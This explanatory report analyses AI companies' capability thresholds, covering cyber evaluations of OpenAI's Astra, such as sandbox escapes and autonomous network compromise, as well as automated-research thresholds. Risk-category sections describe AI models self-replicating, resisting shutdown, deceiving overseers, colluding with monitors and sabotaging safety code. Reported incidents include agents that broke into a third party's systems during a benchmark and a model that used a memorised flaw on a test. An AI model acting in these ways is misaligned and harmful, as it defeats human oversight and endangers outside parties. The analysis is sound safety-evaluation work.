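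With only ten attempts each, the rise from three successes to six could easily be luck (an exact test gives P ≈ 0.37). The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement. The results show that Mythos Preview could sometimes carry out a complete attack by itself, which is part of what OpenAI's High threshold describes. They don't show that it could do so against even a "reasonably hardened" target, and they fall well short of showing that it reached the Critical threshold. Anthropic had no cyber threshold to compare them with.

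### The tests of Astra

OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical model on 7 August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after several days of strong results, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. It had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI paused some work on Astra and kept testing. On 1 September it designated the model Critical, stating that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

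Part of the evidence came from exploit benchmarks, which use flaws in real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main one, ExploitBench. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a short description, the source code and the patch that fixed it, and has five attempts at an exploit. Graders check for 16 signs of progress, the most advanced of which is running any code the attacker chooses. The score for a flaw is the share of the 16 signs that the model demonstrates, or 100% if any attempt achieves the most advanced one. The overall score is the average across the 41 flaws.

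Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish it from a better model. OpenAI also suspected the score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw from its training and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The table gives the results on both versions and on other benchmarks, mostly from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

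| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8 | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newer flaws in V8 | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in applications, V8 and the Linux kernel | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find 183 flaws in two browser engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs operate without their source code, in one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% |
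| Sandbox Bench | Exploit 22 components similar to some in OpenAI's systems | 4.5% | 45.5% |

Astra scored much lower on the newer flaws, which suggests that the original benchmark had exaggerated its ability, although the newer flaws may also be harder. The score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell much further, so Astra's score went from about 1.3 times its predecessor's to about seven times. The contamination check therefore lowered Astra's absolute result but strengthened the case that it was a big advance. During the same test, Astra also discovered and used two zero-days, which it cannot have memorised from public reports. SRE-Bench provides similar evidence because its tasks come from 19 privately developed programs. Astra solved 99.2% of these tasks within four attempts, so this benchmark also has little room left to measure improvement.

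ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model a flaw to work on, while SEC-Bench Pro and Sandbox Bench require it to find flaws itself, but only in individual components. The first way to reach Critical requires a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems without human intervention. To test for this, OpenAI relied mainly on its own security experts, who set Astra to work on a widely used browser and the kernel (the core) of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access, OpenAI's "Ultra" reasoning setting and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of a task).

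After 29 hours Astra had a working exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts found that this build of the browser lacked some protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's privileges to full control. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September attributes this to a chain of several vulnerabilities, while its system card describes an exploit that used one.

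These are strong results, and the request to adapt the browser exploit was at most a minor human intervention. It is less clear whether two targets count as "many". OpenAI also hired Irregular, a security company, whose results cover more systems but are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on current software and hardware with no planted flaws, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser engine and a mobile phone. It solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The browser exploit, for example, worked with the content sandbox switched off.

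That seems to contradict OpenAI's finding, since both ways of reaching Critical require hardened targets. The test conditions may account for much of the difference. Irregular ran its tests without public internet access, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and let it work for many hours on each target. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's predictions of difficulty are certainly imperfect, because Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges and only 30% of the Medium ones. On balance, OpenAI's results are good evidence that Astra can defeat some hardened systems, but Irregular's are a reason to doubt that it can do so routinely.

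### The British tests of December 2026

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency. The hardest was Zero Energy, a simulated corporate network with stronger security and no planted way in. Specialists had reviewed its design for weaknesses, so a model had to find a route its builders did not know about. Zero Energy comes closer than the earlier ranges to testing for the second way of reaching Critical, a new end-to-end strategy against a hardened target.

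AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, by then on sale as GPT-6 Astra, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

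Twelve successes in twelve attempts are much more informative than three in ten. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate has a lower bound of 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%. But that rate applies only to the conditions of the test. As Thesis9 explains, AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards is appropriate when testing for a capability threshold, but the other two conditions made the network easier to attack than a well-run company's would be.

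The missing defenders matter particularly because Astra barely improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests of evasion, or avoiding detection. It averaged 52% against Sol's 51%, while improving in nearly everything else. Matin's remark about defended environments may therefore still be partly true, though it concerned much weaker models. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Those results came three months after the designation, so they are a check on it and not part of its basis.

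*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer". Zero Energy can still show whether another company's model has caught up, but it can't measure how much better the next OpenAI model is. A harder version would need active defenders, so it would test how well models perform against them, which is the ability with the least evidence.

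### Why the evidence is firmer than in biology

A tester can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it takes control of the machine. The software's maintainers can then confirm the flaw and fix it. Nobody can safely do the equivalent with a biological weapon, so the tests for OpenAI's Critical biology threshold use harmless stand-ins. Astra's tasks included predicting how changes to a human protein would affect its function and how well newly found bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. The coronavirus data came from versions of the viruses that could not reproduce.

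Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional cutoff on all four of these tests. Its best score on the coronavirus task was 0.45, against a cutoff of 0.75. Concluding from this that Astra is below Critical in biology requires assuming that such predictions track the ability to design a pathogen and that the cutoff is roughly right. OpenAI chose the coronavirus cutoff after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and concedes that setting one is difficult. Judging the browser exploit required no such assumptions, because it could be tested directly by running it on the official release.

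Failures in cyber tests are less informative than successes. A working exploit proves that the model could produce it, while a failed attempt may only mean that the model needed more time, better tools or another try. A company can therefore conclude with more confidence that a model has crossed a cyber threshold than that it hasn't. Biology quizzes have the opposite problem, since a low score is reassuring but a high one proves little.

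Even with a proven exploit, the amount of harm is uncertain because it depends on how many attackers get access and how quickly defenders patch. Direct testing also carries risk. In the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, AI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into a third party's systems. OpenAI tested Astra with a version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline throughout each run.

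## Thresholds for autonomy and automated AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a capability threshold for AI that does, or greatly speeds up, the research that produces better AI. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold because of what it expected from future models. Unlike the evidence in biology and hacking, the evidence here is mostly the company's rate of progress, which outsiders can't measure without internal data.

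Early policies treated automated research as one part of "autonomy". The term also covered models that survive and copy themselves without permission, and it could be stretched to include trusted models that commit sabotage. These dangers could arise separately. A model could double the speed of AI research and still be unable to earn the money to run itself, and sabotage depends more on access and concealment than on scientific talent.

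### Models that copy themselves

OpenAI's first framework grouped self-improvement and self-replication under one category, Model Autonomy, which the April 2025 version split up. Self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", with capability thresholds and required safeguards, alongside biology and hacking. Self-replication became a "Research Category", which means OpenAI studies the danger and periodically reviews the evidence but has set no threshold for a model to cross.

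The category, in full Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire the resources to keep running and growing, and commit crimes that add up to severe harm, whether or not anyone told it to. The definition leaves out models that rely on abilities from a tracked category, so a model that escaped by hacking would presumably count under cyberattack instead. That makes the category rather narrow, since hacking is an obvious way for a model to escape from a company's computers.

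OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it judged that accounts of how self-replication would cause severe harm were not yet mature enough, but it plans to make self-replication a tracked category if they mature. By contrast, an acceleration in AI research that would be hard to follow seemed plausible, new and potentially impossible to remedy. OpenAI made these judgements more than 16 months before it designated Astra as Critical for hacking, so the reasoning may be out of date.

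A related research category, Long-range Autonomy, covers models that can carry out a long series of actions without human direction, such as a whole cyberattack, including tricking people where necessary. It also has no threshold of its own.

Anthropic's threshold table has no row for self-replication either, but the company considers it as a route to sabotage. Its analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March, included a model's escape with its own weights as one of eight pathways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) looked at a related danger, "rogue deployment", inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In a rogue deployment, AI agents working at a company begin to operate without its permission.

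Google DeepMind always treated autonomy and machine-learning research separately. By September 2025 its framework had two levels for research, one for substantially accelerating AI progress and one for fully automating a research team's work at comparable cost. A more exploratory set of levels covered models that might escape human control, based on whether a model could reason about its situation and act stealthily.

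### Models trusted enough to do damage

Anthropic's sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate" capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system, if directed to, could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

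Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first within AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also includes pathways in which a model sabotages research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The threshold concerns whether a model could do these things, although the risk also depends on whether it is inclined to.

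OpenAI again has a research category, "Undermining Safeguards", but no threshold. The category covers a model's ability and inclination to deceive its overseers, collude with other models that are supposed to monitor it, or plant weaknesses in safety code. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked category, OpenAI has to show that its safeguards are adequate despite any such behaviour it has found. OpenAI thus treats sabotage mainly as a reason to doubt its safeguards, while Anthropic treats it as a danger in its own right.

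Anthropic has somewhat raised its assessment of this danger. In 2025 it argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

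Outside scrutiny of that change was limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

### The automated-research thresholds

Anthropic's automated-research threshold covers systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. It applies to any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company tests only AI research, where models are probably strongest and which could speed up progress in all the other fields.

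There are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. For instance, if these employees cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $4 billion would qualify. Models that did only nine-tenths of the work would not qualify at any price.

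The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in its models' overall capabilities at double the baseline rate.
- The doubling must hold against both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest extended rate it has seen without them, measured over at least three model generations.
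- AI's automation of research or engineering must plausibly be behind much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Comparing progress with the fastest earlier period makes the threshold harder to reach by accident, because a company could easily double its pace after a slow year. The condition about causes has a similar effect. When Claude Mythos Preview made an unusually large advance in April 2026, Anthropic credited human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company admitting that the interviews were its most direct evidence and the hardest to substantiate publicly. If the explanation was right, the advance alone could not have met the threshold, however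 large it was.

OpenAI has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The early sign of this is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is an improvement as large as a model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace that is sustainable for several months.

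### What a doubling means

Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined "effective scale-up" is 3 × 3 = 9 times, equivalent to using nine times the compute with unchanged algorithms. Doubling the rate would fit two years of this progress into one, making the yearly scale-up 9 × 9 = 81 times.

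An 18-fold scale-up in a year is only about 1.3 times the baseline rate of 9-fold, not double it, because each year's progress multiplies the last (log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.32).

For its late sign, OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. At double the pace, a generation takes ten weeks, which fits Anthropic's doubling but is well short of OpenAI's Critical level. The table applies several rates to both examples.

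| Rate compared with baseline | Effective scale-up in a year | Time for a 20-week generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 times | 20 weeks |
| 1.5 | 27 times | 13.3 weeks |
| 1.97 | about 76 times | 10.2 weeks |
| 2 (Anthropic's threshold) | 81 times | 10 weeks |
| 5 (OpenAI's late sign) | 59,049 times | 4 weeks |

The bottom row shows how demanding OpenAI's late sign is, although OpenAI does not define it by effective scale-up. The baselines also differ, because OpenAI compares with 2024 and Anthropic with its fastest extended period without much help from AI. A company could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's late sign, though the early sign might appear sooner.

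Anthropic warns that doubling progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in its assessment of Anthropic, estimates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In Anthropic's example, if compute still grows threefold, an 81-fold scale-up requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient in a year. Since 27 = 3³, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at roughly two to three, allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and how much of it comes from AI.

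Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With compute unchanged, doubling the speed of discovery requires four times the effective labour, and tripling it requires nine times. The labour requirement rises over time because researchers use up the easier discoveries. Cotra tentatively puts the help researchers must already be getting at about tenfold.

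The exact number depends heavily on the assumed square root. If experiments depended more on compute than on labour, the help needed would be even greater. Whatever the exact number, a researcher who writes code twice as fast does not double the company's progress, so a survey in which staff say they are twice as productive would not show that the threshold had been met.

### From the February report to the August report

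Anthropic's evidence about automated research was weak at the start of 2026. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a May review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic's summary of the results also counted one missing answer as a "no".

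METR's more basic objection was that the argument did not account for AI substantially speeding up research before automating all of it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

The second risk report, published on 14 August, covered models up to 15 July and kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating because models now scored too well on its best task-based tests for the results to be informative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming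 harder to measure.

With the tests less useful, the rate of progress mattered more. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the public version of the August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

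A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the overall acceleration was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

### METR's review and its November assessment

Anthropic gave METR access to internal information from 12 August to 29 October. The information included training metrics, staffing data and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, but did not ask to use the unreleased models.

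METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

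METR's complaint is persuasive. As the table shows, a factor of 1.97 means a generation in 10.2 weeks and a factor of 2 means one in 10 weeks, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate for that indicator, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Still, METR did not find that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in July, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

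The larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared the same day and assessed the situation three months later. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3x or 3x.

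The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite benchmark score. In the main analysis, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

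The benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether Anthropic had reached a doubling. The baseline also matters, because the threshold requires a comparison with the fastest extended period of progress. Anthropic may have progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

Unreleased models strengthened the case for a lasting acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the newer internal models are hard to reconcile with the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress otherwise continued as before. One could argue for that view from the public models alone. He also traces how the published estimates rose within weeks, from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 for a later Haiku model, and then METR's 1.9.

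METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the baseline. That would satisfy Anthropic's condition on causes, which requires only that a substantial part of the doubling plausibly come from automation.

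The interviews and polls are inconclusive. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff used emoji to estimate how much faster the best internal model made them, and the average was about 12 times. This is close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence, probably for reasons like those behind its criticisms of the February survey.

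Much of METR's judgement rests on evidence it could not publish, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

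Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted version either, concluded from the public assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is a reasonable reading of METR's central estimate, but it gives little weight to the wide range around that estimate or to the stricter baseline.

### The prospectus and the determination of 10 November

Anthropic announced the determination in its share prospectus, the document in which a company tells investors about its business and risks before selling shares. Zinner compared three versions. The first, filed on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. The second, on 2 November, added that this had already occurred and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

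In the third version, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It was still assessing the data and the implications, and promised further reports. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

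The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's 9 November report on the model's tests and risks, appears to contradict this. It says that Anthropic does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, which rules out the first way of meeting the threshold.

But the second way depends on how quickly a series of models improves, so Mythos 5.2 could fall short by itself even if Anthropic's overall progress and its forecasts for the next models pointed to a doubling. Anthropic can count those forecasts because the wording is "observe or expect." The card and the prospectus are therefore compatible, although they use "the threshold" to refer to different questions.

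It makes sense to count expectations because by the time benchmark trends reveal faster progress, researchers have already built the models responsible. A company that waited for clear proof of a doubling might get it only after AI had contributed to another generation of models. A company at 1.97 is also so close to a doubling that it should probably expect one if AI is driving progress and the trend points to greater acceleration, as the threshold's other conditions require.

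The weakness is that "expect" has no time limit. Under a literal reading, a company that expected a doubling five years from now would meet the same condition as one that expected it next month. The prospectus does not state which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for a future model but could not share them.

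## How a company decides that a threshold has been crossed

A model crosses a threshold when it gains the ability that the threshold describes, even if nobody has noticed. The public hears instead about the designation, a company's statement about the crossing, which can be too early, too late or wrong. Companies make four kinds of claim about where a model stands, and these differ in strength and in what they justify.

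| Claim | Example | What it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed | OpenAI on Astra and hacking, September 2026 | Full safeguards, and telling others that the ability exists |
| A crossing cannot be ruled out | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and biology, May 2025 | Precautions and more testing |
| A crossing is expected | Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | Preparing safeguards before anyone needs them |
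| The model is safely below | OpenAI on all its models, April 2025 | Carrying on as before |

Saying that a crossing "cannot be ruled out" describes the evidence more than the model, and a company with poor tests could truthfully say it of almost any model. OpenAI first said it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and more than three weeks later it said that the model had crossed it.

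Showing that a model is safely below a threshold takes more than failing to find that it has crossed. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A company may think that a model is probably below a threshold but be unable to show that it is safely below. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the automated-research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

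These claims also go out of date quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. Three months later it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

### Why companies act before they are sure

A company that doesn't know whether its model has crossed can make two kinds of mistake.

| | Company adds safeguards | Company does not |
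|---|---|---|
| **Model has crossed** | The safeguards reduce a real danger | Missed crossing: people can use a dangerous ability with little to stop them |
| **Model has not crossed** | False alarm: delay, expense and blocked legitimate work | Nothing lost |

Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, and p the probability that the model has crossed. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

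p > F / (F + M)

If missing a crossing would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should add safeguards whenever the probability that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1%. At 5%, it should add them even though the model has probably not crossed. A precautionary designation can therefore be sensible and still be weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

A company loses sales and time from a false alarm, while most of the harm from a missed crossing would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore wait for a much higher probability of a crossing than one that counted everyone's.

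False alarms also become more disruptive at higher thresholds. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at what it called reasonable cost, but warned that this might not remain true at higher levels. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive security work. Companies will therefore probably be more willing to act on a mere possibility at lower thresholds.

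### Drawing out what a model can do

OpenAI designs its tests to approximate the most an attacker could get out of a model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions, and the best available scaffolds (the software and tools around a model). If the company plans to release the weights, testers may also need to train the model further, since attackers could. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people will later find better techniques.

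In practice, testers fall short of this. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic said that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

Anthropic's original policy had a numerical margin for error. The company had to test again after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training compute with algorithmic improvements, and its tests were meant to leave a sixfold buffer below the threshold. A model that would need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below it. But nobody could predict capabilities that precisely, and Anthropic had never explicitly designed its tests in one domain around the buffer.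 In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect test results.

### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores fixed in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. It also considers how trustworthy the test is and any other evidence, so a high score alone does not determine the decision.

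In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It thought that preset tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. These are good reasons, but outsiders could no longer compare a result with a pass mark set before testing. In its current policy, Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

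### Who decides, and who can overrule them

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Company leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports.

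At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report and collect internal criticism of it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. They share the decision afterwards with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic's policy does not require the board and the Trust to approve a risk report unless the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that other companies' models make much of the danger unavoidable.

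Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework made internal bodies, such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, responsible for approving the company's response. It gave nobody outside the company the power to overrule them.

Chief executives have a conflict of interest when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. In a 2024 online discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critic objected that a chief executive has a huge incentive to deploy models because holding back might jeopardise the company. Someone replied that, under the new policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold. Even if that describes the procedure accurately, the incentive remains, because approving the report allows the company to release the model.

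Employees provide some check on these decisions. Anthropic must show the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, and its staff can report violations anonymously. OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

### What outside reviewers may see and publish

Anthropic has the more detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers receive the risk report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it. Anthropic may redact only what the law requires or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They can't have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. The chief executive and the responsible scaling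 officer have normally approved the report before reviewers see it, so reviewers can't stop the company, though their comments may embarrass it.

Anthropic has to arrange such a review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it therefore does not have to arrange the review that might have caught the mistake.

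It is also unclear whether the November 2026 determination triggered the requirement. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, but the rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold. The Trust could make the question moot by requesting a review, which it has had the power to do for any risk report since April 2026. Mowshowitz notes that it did not use that power for the August report.

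Anthropic has nevertheless voluntarily given METR considerable access. For its first sabotage report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR and to an internal "Stress-Testing Team", and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, again with an unredacted copy, and found that it generally represented its evidence clearly. METR's later *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was much harsher about the company's argument on automated research. In an updated version of that review, METR anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report. Outside criticism can evidently improve a company's argument even when it doesn't change the conclusion.

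Anthropic also took the unusual step of having its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company gave the model access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether the draft omitted or misrepresented anything. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the section it covered as largely faithful, but judged one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an informative incident. It also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The exercise gave readers facts they would not otherwise have had, though a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer.

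OpenAI's framework makes outside involvement optional. If the company thinks a release warrants deeper testing, it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and the Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for their opinion on the evidence. The framework doesn't guarantee that outsiders can read the internal case for a decision and publish a critique.

### The zone of ambiguity

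In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that its thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had anticipated. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. It gave biology as an example of this "zone of ambiguity," because its models had passed the quick tests but the results didn't prove that the risk was either low or high.

Suppose a company thinks a model is equally likely to be above or below a threshold, and gives it a biology quiz that 99% of models above the threshold and 90% of models below it would pass. If the model fails, the probability that it has crossed the threshold drops from 50% to 9%. If it passes, the probability rises only to 52%. The quiz is useful while some models still fail it, but the company learns almost nothing from it once they all pass.

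A test is "saturated" when models score too well for their results to distinguish them. The usual remedy is a harder test, but its results can be difficult to interpret. CoBench, a recent example, measures how many of Anthropic's past internal problems a model can trace to their root cause. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, and treats 85% as the score of a model that could fully replace its researchers. According to Mowshowitz, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model called Model 2 scored 62.8%.

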